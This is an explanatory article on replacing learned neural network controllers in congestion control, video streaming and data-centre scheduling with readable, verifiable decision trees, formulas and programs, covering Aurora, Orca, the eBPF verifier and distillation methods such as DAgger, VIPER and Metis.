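# Replacing Neural Network Controllers in Networking and Control with Verifiable Symbolic Algorithms

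## What does a learned network controller do, and what could replace it?

A controller is a program that repeatedly measures a system and chooses an action after each measurement. Controllers decide how fast a computer sends data over the internet, which video quality a player fetches next and how a drone corrects its course. For decades engineers wrote these programs by hand. Since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks as controllers, and on some tests the networks beat the handwritten programs. But a trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by looking at them. Other researchers therefore try to replace the network with something short, such as a decision tree, a formula or a few lines of code, that an engineer can inspect and perhaps prove something about.

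A controller's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A *neural policy* uses a neural network to compute the action, while a *symbolic policy* is a tree, a formula, a table of rules or a program. All of these have been used for Internet congestion control, which is simple enough to follow with arithmetic.

### How a sender fills a link

Data crosses the internet in packets, often of about 1,500 bytes, over a chain of links. The slowest link on the path is the *bottleneck*, and it limits how fast data can arrive. When packets reach it faster than it can carry them, the router in front of it holds the excess in a *queue* and drops whatever does not fit. The receiver sends back an acknowledgement for what arrives. The time from sending a packet to getting its acknowledgement is the *round-trip time*.

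In *congestion control*, each sender decides how fast to send data, aiming to use shared links well without overloading them. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* that the sender typically has no explicit information about the link's capacity, the size of the queue or the number of competing connections. It has to guess these from packet delays and losses.

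If a bottleneck link carries 30 megabits per second (Mbps) and a round trip takes 60 milliseconds when the queue is empty, the link can carry 30,000,000 × 0.06 = 1,800,000 bits per round trip, which is 225,000 bytes, or 150 packets of 1,500 bytes. This is the *bandwidth-delay product*, the amount of data in flight (sent but not yet acknowledged) that keeps the link busy with nothing waiting. With 75 packets in flight, the link is idle half the time. With 300, data arrives no faster than with 150, and the extra 150 packets wait in the queue, which adds 60 milliseconds and doubles the round-trip time. If the queue has room for 1,000 packets, the sender can have up to 1,150 in flight before it loses any, and by then each packet waits 400 milliseconds in the queue, whereas with room for only ten, losses begin above 160.

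Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026) note in *BBR Congestion Control* that a sender with exactly one bandwidth-delay product of data in flight can still create a queue of up to that size if it sends all the data in one burst.

The classic way to find the right amount of data to send is to increase it until packets are lost. *TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) sets out the standard version for TCP, the protocol that governs much of the internet's data transfer. The sender keeps a *congestion window*, a cap on the data in flight. With packets of the size used here, the window starts at no more than three packets and can roughly double every round trip, so six doublings can take it past 150. After this opening phase, the sender grows the window by about one packet per round trip, and when it detects a loss, it cuts the window to about half of what was in flight. If acknowledgements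 stop and a timer runs out, the window falls to a single packet. The pattern of slow growth and sharp cuts is called *additive increase with multiplicative decrease*, or AIMD.

On the example link with the ten-packet queue, AIMD grows its window to 160 packets, loses a packet and halves the window to 80. The link then runs at 53% of capacity, and the sender needs 70 round trips, a little over four seconds, to fill it again. Xu, Ha and colleagues report in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* that CUBIC is the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems. It cuts the window only to 70%, here 112 packets, and then grows it along a cubic curve that flattens near the size at which the last loss occurred.

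Both rules treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion, but packets are also lost for other reasons. A phone moving between base stations, for example, loses packets even on an empty link. Cardwell and colleagues put CUBIC's maximum throughput at 3 Mbps with a 100-millisecond round trip and 1% loss, however fast the link is. Their own algorithm, BBR, instead estimates the bandwidth-delay product by multiplying the recent delivery rate by the lowest recent round-trip time, and adjusts its sending to that estimate. BBR is also handwritten, so AIMD is not the only handwritten alternative to a neural network.

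### Aurora, a neural network that sets the rate

*Reinforcement learning* produces a policy by trial and error. At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number called the *reward*. The total reward over a run is the *return*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

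Jay and colleagues applied this recipe to congestion control and named the result Aurora. The sender is the agent. Aurora divides time into *monitor intervals*, sets a sending rate at the start of each and keeps it fixed until the interval ends. From the acknowledgements it then computes three statistics:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the mean delay in this interval divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far;
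- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged.

On the example link, a latency ratio of 2 means 60 milliseconds of queueing, and a sending ratio of 1.01 means that about 1% of packets were lost. The designers left out absolute delays, which vary with the length of the cable, because they hoped that a policy trained on one kind of link would then work on others.

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that rebuilt the controller, list its dimensions. The statistics from the last ten intervals make thirty inputs. They pass through one layer of 32 units and another of 16 to a single output *a* between −1 and 1. That takes 1,488 weights, which is tiny for a neural network and still far too many to read. The output changes the previous rate *x*ₜ₋₁ into the next one:

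*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ · (1 + α*a*) if *a* ≥ 0, and *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ / (1 − α*a*) if *a* < 0, with α = 0.025.

One interval can therefore raise the rate by at most 2.5%, and doubling it takes about 28 intervals. The small α damps oscillation.

The reward is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as the fraction of packets that no acknowledgement covers. On the fastest link in training, which carries 500 packets per second, full use earns 5,000 points. An extra 100 milliseconds of delay costs 100 points, and so does a loss rate of 5%. A policy that maximises this sum will put up with a good deal of queueing for 3% more throughput. On the slowest training link, with 100 packets per second, the same delay eats a tenth of what full use earns. The weights are the designers' choice, and a video call would want different ones.

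The agent trained in a simulator with one sender. Capacities ranged from 1.2 to 6 Mbps, delays from 50 to 500 milliseconds, queues from 2 to 2,981 packets and random loss from 0 to 5%. The agent learned quickly with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and more slowly with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, it learned nothing useful. This makes sense, since the penalty for overfilling a queue comes some intervals later.

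On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, the trained Aurora policy kept the link well used while CUBIC kept backing off. The history of the statistics contains the information Aurora needs to distinguish random loss from congestion loss, because random loss stays the same whatever the sender does, while congestion loss grows with the sending rate. Mbrice and Liu found a similar gap on a simulated link that switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds, where their copy of Aurora used 93.8% of the capacity and CUBIC used 65.5%.

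They also ran the two on one simulated link, where Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput. Aurora's reward has no term for other senders, and its policy was trained without any on the link. Jay and colleagues had listed fairness as an open problem, and they worried that an agent trained alongside TCP might learn to cause losses on purpose to make TCP back off.

### Four ways to write a policy down

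Aurora's design needs a function that maps recent statistics to a change in sending rate, but that function doesn't have to be a neural network. The rules below are toy examples of the four usual forms, and they use only the latency ratio and sending ratio from the latest interval.

A *decision tree* asks one question at a time until it reaches an action:

```
latency ratio above 1.25?
   yes: cut the rate by 5%
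   no:  sending ratio above 1.05?
           yes: keep the rate
           no:  raise the rate by 2%
```

On the example link the first threshold corresponds to a round trip of 75 milliseconds, with about 37 packets in the queue.

A *formula* computes the change directly:

new rate = old rate × (1 + 0.1 × (1.2 − latency ratio))

When the queue is empty, the latency ratio is 1 and the formula raises the rate by 2%. It holds the rate steady at a ratio of 1.2 and cuts it by 3% at 1.5. The formula changes the rate in proportion to the ratio's distance from 1.2, whereas the tree jumps from one action to another.

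A *rule table* divides the possible observations into boxes and gives an action for each:

| Latency ratio | Sending ratio up to 1.05 | Sending ratio above 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.1 | raise by 2% | keep |
| above 1.1, up to 1.25 | keep | cut by 5% |
| above 1.25 | cut by 5% | cut by 10% |

A *program* can do all of this and can also remember things between intervals:

```
if draining:
    rate = 0.95 * rate
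    if latency_ratio < 1.05: draining = false
else:
    rate = 1.02 * rate
    if latency_ratio > 1.25: draining = true
```

Here a latency ratio of 1.15 leads to a cut if the sender is emptying the queue and to an increase otherwise. The toy tree cannot make this distinction because it uses data from only one interval and stores no state.

Real examples can be nearly as short. Agarwal (2024) presented an if/else rule for setting the sending rate. If the estimated queue exceeds one packet, the rule sets the rate to an estimate of the link's capacity minus a term that grows with the queue. Otherwise, it sends at roughly twice a capacity estimate. The work used an SMT solver, rather than a neural network, to search for a rule that keeps the link at least 80% busy within set limits on delay and loss. An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints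 or proves that none exist. Remy, an older system, also uses no neural network and computes a protocol from a person's stated assumptions about the network.

These forms overlap, since any tree is also a program of nested ifs and can have a formula at each leaf. Size affects readability more than form does, because a person can follow a tree with three leaves but not one with five thousand. The function can also be too simple. Jay and colleagues trained linear models, in which the action is a weighted sum of the statistics, and these did noticeably worse than a network with a single layer. A good replacement for Aurora therefore probably needs branches or nonlinear formulas.

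### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Researchers recommend symbolic policies as "verifiable", and the word covers three different claims.

It can mean that a person can read the policy, and can trace any action back to the conditions that produced it.

"Verifiable" can mean that a machine can check that the code is safe to run. Linux uses eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the whole machine. The kernel's documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes how a checker examines each program in two steps before it may run. The checker first maps the program's possible paths and rejects any program with loops or unreachable instructions (newer kernels accept loops that provably end). It then follows every path from the first instruction and tracks what each register and part of the stack holds. If a program adds two memory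 addresses, for example, the checker stops treating the result as an address.

"Verifiable" can also mean that somebody has proved a property of the policy's behaviour, such as "the link stays at least 80% busy". This is called *formal verification*, and the proof covers every input or starting state in a stated range. For congestion control, the proof also needs a model of the network. In *"Solving" Congestion Control*, Arun describes a model in which a finite queue feeds a link of constant speed, and an adversary may then delay each packet by up to *D* seconds, in any pattern that keeps the packets in order. An algorithm proved to work in this model works on every path that fits it, but the proof doesn't cover a path where this extra delay exceeds *D* for even one packet.

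None of the three implies either of the others. The toy formula above is very easy to read, but it is broken. On the example link with a ten-packet queue, a full queue adds only 4 milliseconds, so the latency ratio never exceeds 1.07 and the formula keeps raising the rate by more than 1% per interval indefinitely, regardless of losses. Experts also miss flaws in real algorithms. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) introduced CCAC, a tool that either proves a claim about a congestion control algorithm or produces a *counterexample*, a concrete run that violates the claim. According to Arun, CCAC found previously unknown performance problems in BBR and in AIMD, which engineers had been reading for three decades. Readable code can also be unsafe, since even a ten-line program can read past the end of its list of measurements.

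Code can pass the kernel's safety checks and still manage traffic badly. For example, the checker would accept a program that only doubles the sending rate at every call, because the program touches no forbidden memory and always finishes. The checker doesn't test whether the program would congest a link.

A policy does not have to be readable for its behaviour to be proved. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, check properties of trained networks directly, including Aurora. For example, a higher loss rate should not make the sender speed up. A successful check covers a whole range of inputs, but the weights remain as opaque as before. A proof about an algorithm also does not automatically hold for its code. Allman and colleagues give a common formula for growing the window, which adds the squared packet size divided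 by the current window. This increment is always positive in exact arithmetic, but in the integer arithmetic that TCP software usually uses, it rounds down to zero once the window passes about two megabytes. The window then stops growing unless the programmer rounds up.

### Replacing a network and explaining it

A tree or a formula can also explain a neural policy without replacing it. An engineer fits a small tree to the network's decisions, reads the tree and leaves the network running. The fitting may be the same as for a replacement, but the errors have different consequences. Suppose the tree picks the same action as the network on 98% of observations (this share is its *fidelity*) and each monitor interval lasts one 60-millisecond round trip. The two then disagree about once every three seconds. If the tree is only an explanation, it is wrong about what the sender does at those moments,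 and a proof about the tree doesn't cover them.

In a replacement, the tree sets the sending rate instead of the network. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (Sharan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) derives SymbolicPCC, whose formulas run in place of the network, from a network modelled on Aurora. Where the tree disagrees with the old network, throughput may fall or even rise, but the rules the engineer reads are the ones the sender follows.

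## Why prefer a readable algorithm to a neural network?

A tree or formula may carry less traffic than the neural network it replaces, so it needs to offer engineers other benefits. Advocates of symbolic policies promise faster decisions, code that can run where a neural network cannot, more predictable behaviour, easier debugging and easier proofs. The evidence is strong on speed but mixed on predictability, where some of it favours neural networks.

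### Computing cost per decision

Speed matters most inside data centres. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, say a decision there must be made within one to two microseconds, about one round trip. They started from RL-CC, a neural policy that had done well in simulation. It is small, with fewer than 3,000 weights in layers of 32 and 16 units and a further 16-unit layer that stores information from earlier steps. On an NVIDIA network card it still took 450 microseconds per decision, or a few hundred round trips. The team then *distilled* the network, meaning that they fitted decision trees to its actions, and the trees decide in 0.9 microseconds. The neural version failed to control congestion on this card, so the learned policy could be used there only as trees.

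The speed argument is much weaker on the open internet. The example link has a 60-millisecond round trip, so a sender that decides once per round trip would spend less than 1% of its time deciding, even if each decision took 450 microseconds. A server with thousands of connections has to make these decisions for every one of them. A processor as slow as the card's would be fully busy with 133 connections, but server processors are much faster. Sharan and colleagues also count speed among the advantages of SymbolicPCC's formulas.

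### What an operating system kernel accepts

TCP normally runs in the kernel, and a controller that runs there can react to every acknowledgement without handing data to an ordinary program and waiting for the answer. But kernel code normally may not use floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Floating-point API*. This rule saves time because the kernel doesn't have to save and restore a program's floating-point registers whenever the program calls it. On some processors, developers can still use floating-point code in the kernel if they put it in a separate file and save the registers around each use.

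A small tree needs no fractions. The test "latency ratio above 1.25" becomes "4 × delay is greater than 5 × lowest delay", and a 5% cut becomes a multiplication by 19 followed by a division by 20. Engineers can also convert a network's weights to whole numbers, but Dubeyko (2026) argues in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* that the conversion makes models inaccurate. Dubeyko would rather run the model in user space, where ordinary programs run, and have it send recommendations to the kernel. But the same paper lists neural networks that do run in the kernel, including those LiteFlow has used for congestion control and a small one that another group wrote in eBPF to detect ransomware.

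Developers have been able to write TCP congestion control in eBPF since Linux 5.6, according to eBPF Docs' *Struct ops tcp_congestion_ops*. The kernel's verifier must accept a program before it can run. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* lists the main conditions: the program must finish, access only memory it is allowed to use, never read memory it hasn't written, and release any lock it takes.

The checker works with ranges of possible values. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the checker follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. Suppose a controller stores its last ten delay measurements in a list, numbered 0 to 9. If the checker can't establish that the position being read is at most 9, it rejects the program, even if the position would never reach 10 in practice.

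The checker goes through a loop one iteration at a time and gives up after examining a million instructions. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, notes that nested loops can hit this limit even with modest bounds. Computing a layer of a neural network takes a nested loop, because the program goes through every input for every unit. At roughly ten instructions per weight, Aurora's 1,488 weights take about 15,000 instructions, well under the limit. Two neighbouring layers of 320 units, with 102,400 weights between them, would take just over a million, so the developer would have to split the program into parts that the checker examines separately. The kernel's rules therefore favour short symbolic policies but still allow small networks.

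The checker doesn't test performance. Solleza, Adam and colleagues warn in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (2025) that accepted code may still run slowly. In Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues' *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), congestion control programs written by a language model and accepted by the checker used from 23% to 98% of a 12 Mbps link.

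### Orca: a network that acts less often

Orca (2020) avoids both the speed problem and the kernel's rules by keeping a classical algorithm, CUBIC, in the kernel and running a neural network in user space. CUBIC adjusts the congestion window at every acknowledgement, and the neural network makes a coarser correction once per monitoring interval. On the example link, a full window brings up to 150 acknowledgements per round trip. If the monitoring interval lasts one round trip, the neural network acts once for up to 150 CUBIC adjustments, so it doesn't need to be fast.

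Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, give Orca's reward as

(throughput − λ × loss) / maximum bandwidth × *D*,

where λ sets the penalty for lost packets. The factor *D* is 1 as long as the round-trip time stays below γ times the lowest one observed, and γ here is a margin for harmless queueing. Above that margin, *D* equals γ × lowest round-trip time / current round-trip time, so doubling the round-trip time halves the reward. The reward therefore depends on a good estimate of the delay on an empty path.

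### Predictable behaviour

If handwritten rules are more predictable than neural networks, their performance should suffer less when conditions change. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compares the handwritten CUBIC and BBRv3 with three neural controllers: Orca; Sage, which learned from recordings of existing algorithms; and Astraea, whose reward includes fairness. It also tests Vivace, which has no neural network and keeps trying slightly different rates to improve an explicit score. All the experiments used Mininet, which emulates a network on one computer but runs the real protocol code. They took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows, with queues of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the bandwidth-delay product.

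To test fairness, the researchers mostly had two flows share a 100 Mbps link and compared their *goodput*, the rate at which useful data arrives. With a queue of one bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice the goodput of the other, while CUBIC flows shared the link much more evenly. Astraea was very fair at round-trip times of up to 140 milliseconds, the top of its training range, and less fair at 160 milliseconds and above. But when the two flows had different round-trip times, Astraea was the fairest of all the controllers, and CUBIC did badly. BBRv3 was substantially unfair with the largest queue. With the smallest queue, a single Orca flow competing with several CUBIC flows got nearly 100 times their average goodput.

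The neural controllers did well on efficiency. When four flows shared a link with a 20-millisecond round trip, nearly every controller used most of the capacity. Sage and Astraea kept delays low in the larger queues, whereas CUBIC and BBRv3 let the queues build up.

The neural controllers did much worse on responsiveness. Every ten seconds, the researchers drew a new capacity between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new empty-path round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. CUBIC followed the changes best and BBRv3 came close. Astraea achieved less than half the possible goodput, and Sage had the lowest average. When the researchers varied random loss, up to 5%, instead of the round-trip time, the three neural controllers did slightly better than before, while CUBIC and BBRv3 slowed sharply.

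Mazilu and colleagues attribute much of the neural controllers' trouble with changing delays to their baseline, which is the lowest round-trip time seen so far. If a new route raises the empty-path delay on the example link from 60 to 120 milliseconds, the latency ratio is 2 even with an empty queue. But the toy tree from the previous section would fail in the same way, because it cuts the rate by 5% whenever the ratio exceeds 1.25 and so would keep cutting indefinitely. A symbolic policy distilled from one of these networks could easily have the same fault, since it would use the same inputs.

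Chen and colleagues' tool, CCLab, trains a neural network as an adversary to make both handwritten and learned controllers fail. CCLab rewards the adversary for lowering the share of the link's capacity that the controller uses, and penalizes it if queueing delay falls below its normal level. Without the penalty, the controller might use less capacity only because it was trading throughput for shorter queues.

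In one set of tests, the adversary falsified the controller's estimate of the lowest round-trip time by up to 50% in either direction. Link utilization fell from 81% to 74% for Orca and from 94% to 92% for Canopy, a related learned controller whose training includes formal verification. It fell from 81% to 67% for BBR and from 71% to 60% for Vegas, an older handwritten algorithm that responds to delay. With errors of at most 5%, only BBR's utilization fell by more than one percentage point.

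In the more realistic tests, the adversary varied the link's capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps without changing the measurements. The researchers built one capacity trace against each of six controllers, then ran every controller on all six traces. The table gives the percentage of capacity each controller used, with random capacity changes as the baseline.

| Controller | Random changes | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces | Largest loss, in points |
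|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| CUBIC | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
| TCP LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more robust, and suggest this is because those controllers react faster. On one trace, Orca and Canopy changed their windows from step to step more than six times as much as any of the handwritten algorithms did.

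The conclusion is broader than the tests support. The tests included only two learned controllers. TCP LP, which lost the most, is a background protocol designed to give way to other traffic. CUBIC lost 7.7 points and Orca lost 10.1, each on the trace built against it. CUBIC lost much more on the trace built against Vegas. The tests also kept the link's own delay fixed at 10 milliseconds, and the neural controllers handled changes in that delay badly in Mininet.

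Still, CCLab's results seriously undermine the expectation that handwritten rules will be more robust just because people can read them. Neither study tested a tree or formula distilled from a network, so the results don't show how robust such a replacement would be.

### Debugging and repair

A readable controller is easier to diagnose when it fails. Chen and colleagues could explain TCP LP's losses step by step. The capacity in the adversary's trace rises and falls in waves, and each fall leaves some packets in the queue. After several waves, the smoothed delay crosses a fixed threshold, and TCP LP cuts its window sharply. It then rebuilds the window slowly and misses the capacity that comes back. An engineer can find that threshold in the code and decide whether to change it.

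Mazilu and colleagues traced BBRv3's unfairness in large queues to a second flow that leaves its start-up phase too early, with too low a bandwidth estimate. They could offer only plausible explanations for Orca's behavior. Orca's designers had credited its fairness partly to the AIMD pattern of its underlying algorithm, but the Mininet tests cast doubt on that explanation.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2018) made an early version of this case against black boxes in *Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking*. They studied DeepRM, a neural network that decides which computing job to run next. In one example with two waiting jobs, the second should go first. When the researchers shortened the first job slightly, DeepRM ran it first, and the average slowdown rose from 4.3 to 4.95. They attributed the mistake to training with too few short jobs that need a lot of the scarcest resource. In a handwritten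 scheduler, an engineer could add a condition for such jobs.

DeepRM's hidden layer has only 20 units, and Zheng and colleagues could partly interpret them. One unit responded to the length of the second job only when it was between 5 and 15 time steps, and a decision tree could express nearly the same thing with two tests. Many networks in this field are about as small, so calling them "black boxes" somewhat overstates the problem.

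Engineers can also repair a neural network without understanding it, by training it further. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with adversarial traces mixed in at a rate of one in five. Its link utilization on the trace built against it rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, but its average queueing delay on the ordinary synthetic traces also rose, from 14 to 21 milliseconds. Retraining may change any of the network's actions. If an engineer instead edits one leaf of a decision tree, the action changes only for observations that reach that leaf, so the engineer can see which cases the edit affects, although the new action also changes what the sender observes next.

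### Ease of proof

Some properties of a small tree are easy to prove. For example, the toy tree never raises the rate when the latency ratio exceeds 1.25, because its first branch cuts the rate in that case. A solver can check a larger tree one leaf at a time, and the conditions leading to each leaf are simple comparisons.

In a neural network, every weight can affect every output. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. A network with 48 such units, the number of hidden units in Aurora, has up to 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations of active and inactive units. Solvers can rule out most of these without listing them, so proofs about a network like Aurora are still possible, but they take more computation than proofs about a readable algorithm. ReGuard and diffRL are attempts to guard or verify a neural network without replacing it.

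These advantages shrink as the symbolic policy grows. Mazilu and colleagues say that Remy's protocols, like deep reinforcement learning, are hard to reason about. Remy's protocols are not neural networks, but they can distinguish a very large number of situations. Fuhrer and colleagues chose gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, for the network card. That made the controller 500 times faster, but an engineer who wants to know why it cut the rate has to follow all of those trees.

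## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

Distillation starts with a trained network, the *teacher*. An engineer runs it in a simulator or on a real link and records each observation and the network's action. A tree-fitting program then builds a decision tree, the *student*, to reproduce as many of these actions as possible.

The usual algorithm, CART, tries every threshold on every input and keeps the split that best separates the actions. It scores a group of recordings by its impurity, 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of the group with action *k*. A group that is half "raise" and half "cut" has an impurity of 0.5, a group split 90 to 10 has 0.18, and a group with a single action has 0. CART splits until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit. Each remaining group becomes a leaf labeled with its most common action.

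### Why plain copying goes wrong

Recordings of the teacher cover only the situations the teacher gets into. Suppose the teacher never lets the latency ratio go above 1.3 on the example link, whose queue has room for 1,000 packets. A tree fitted to these recordings has no threshold above 1.3, so it chooses the same action at a ratio of 5 as at 1.3. If that action is a 2% cut, it suits a short queue but is far too weak for a long one. A single mistake can therefore take the student into situations where most of its actions are wrong.

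Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose each step of a run costs between 0 and 1, the run lasts *T* steps, and the student picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. Then

cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* is there because the student can make its first mistake at any step, and the other because that mistake can spoil every later step. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1. The bound can't be improved in general, because on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

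Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering. Recording more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student often got stuck right against an obstacle because its training data had no example of getting away.

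### DAgger: asking the teacher about the student's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the teacher, record its observations and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the observations it meets.
3. Work out which action the teacher would have chosen for each of them, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new student to all the data collected so far.
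5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in test runs.

On the example link, the first tree might let the ratio climb to 5. The teacher would make a large cut there, and the next tree would gain a branch for that case. When the teacher is a neural network, querying it takes little compute because each output requires only one evaluation. But its outputs may be poor in situations that were rare in its training.

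In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 recordings. After 15 rounds the student no longer fell off the track.

The bound also improves, to

cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + *uT*ε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate of the best possible student on the pooled data, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always repair the damage at a cost of 3, the middle term in the example is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. Congestion control is usually forgiving in this respect, since an overfull queue drains within a few round trips once the sender slows down enough. Balancing a pole is not, because a pole that has fallen stays down.

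### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every wrong action as equally bad, so the tree spends leaves on states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the teacher's estimates of future reward. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher from then on, and *V*(*s*) is the expected return from following the teacher throughout. VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before each fit it draws a new data set from the recordings, choosing each state with a probability proportional to

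*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there.

The table shows this calculation for three invented states on the example link with a ten-packet queue. The teacher always picks the action with the highest *Q*.

| Packets in flight | *Q*(raise) | *Q*(keep) | *Q*(cut) | Weight | Share of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (link half used) | 100 | 97 | 94 | 100 − 94 = 6 | 10% |
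| 150 (link full, queue empty) | 88 | 92 | 88 | 92 − 88 = 4 | 7% |
| 159 (queue nearly full) | 40 | 75 | 90 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 83% |

Suppose the recordings contain each state equally often, and the tree may have only one threshold and two leaves. It must then get one state wrong. Without weights, CART treats all three possible mistakes as equal. It might put 150 and 159 in one leaf and keep the rate in both, which loses 15 points at 159. With weights, a mistake at 159 would affect 83% of the data, so CART gives that state its own leaf. The other two states share a leaf that outputs "raise", the more common action there, which loses 4 points at 150.

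Choosing "keep" in the shared leaf would have lost only 3 points, at 75. VIPER's weights don't reflect this because they depend on the worst action in each state, even if the tree would never choose that action.

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted method in which *u* no longer appears, because the weights already account for how serious mistakes are. The proof requires a convex loss function, which tree fitting doesn't have, so for trees the bound is a reason to think weighting should help, but not a guarantee. If a teacher produces only action probabilities and no *Q*, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities instead, so a state gets a high weight if the teacher gives some action a probability near zero.

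In the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (counting both tests and leaves) to match the teacher's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

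Bastani and colleagues also constructed a case where fidelity is badly misleading. The teacher walks left along a corridor and, just before the end, turns off to collect *T* points. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but it collects nothing. If the student always walks right instead, it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches another exit, where the reward is less than one point below *T*.

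### Metis: trees for video streaming and flow scheduling

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) brought this method to networking with a tool called Metis. Metis collects data with a DAgger loop, weights the data as VIPER does, and prunes the resulting tree by removing the branches that add the least accuracy for their size.

The method was tried on two neural controllers, Pensieve and AuTO. Pensieve chooses one of six bitrates, between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps), for the next four seconds of a video. Its score rises with bitrate and falls with stalls and abrupt changes in quality. AuTO schedules traffic in a data centre. One of its neural networks gives each long flow a priority, a rate limit and a path, and another sets the queue thresholds for short flows.

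| | Pensieve | AuTO, long flows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 25 | 143 |
| Possible actions | 6 | 108 |
| Leaves in the tree | 200 | 2,000 |
| Fidelity | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Performance lost | under 0.6% | under 2% (all of AuTO) |

The tree for short flows also has 2,000 leaves. Fitting each of these trees took less than a minute, compared with hours for training the networks.

The Pensieve tree's choice differs from its teacher's on about one video chunk in six, or once every 25 seconds, but its score is almost as high, so most of these differences must hardly affect the score. VIPER's weights improved the score on 73% of the network traces, with a median gain of 1.5%.

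The trees made decisions faster and took less time to download. AuTO's neural network took 62 milliseconds per decision, and many short flows finished before it could respond. The tree took about 2.3 milliseconds, which was 26.8 times faster, so the scheduler could make individual decisions for 33% more flows on one set of traffic. When Meng and colleagues let the tree schedule medium-sized flows as well, flows finished 1.5% to 4.4% sooner on average, although the tree had not been trained on flows of that size. A version on a programmable network card took 9.37 microseconds per decision. Pensieve's neural network required a viewer's browser to download 1,370 kilobytes, which delayed the page by more than nine seconds on a 1,200 kbps connection, compared with 0.06 seconds for the tree.

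Meng and colleagues also used the Pensieve tree to improve the controller. The tree's top two layers test only the bitrate of the previous chunk, which suggested that this input matters more than the network's design allowed for. They connected this input directly to the output layer and retrained the network, which then scored 5.1% higher on average.

Meng and colleagues also investigated why Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps, a fault other researchers had already reported. On a steady 3,000 kbps link, the right choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. They suspect that training kept reinforcing four bitrates that worked fairly well and abandoned the other two. Fixing the network would have meant changing the reward and retraining for hours or days, with no assurance of success. To fix the tree, they duplicated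 recordings of the two missing bitrates until each made up about 1% of the data, then refitted the tree. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average.

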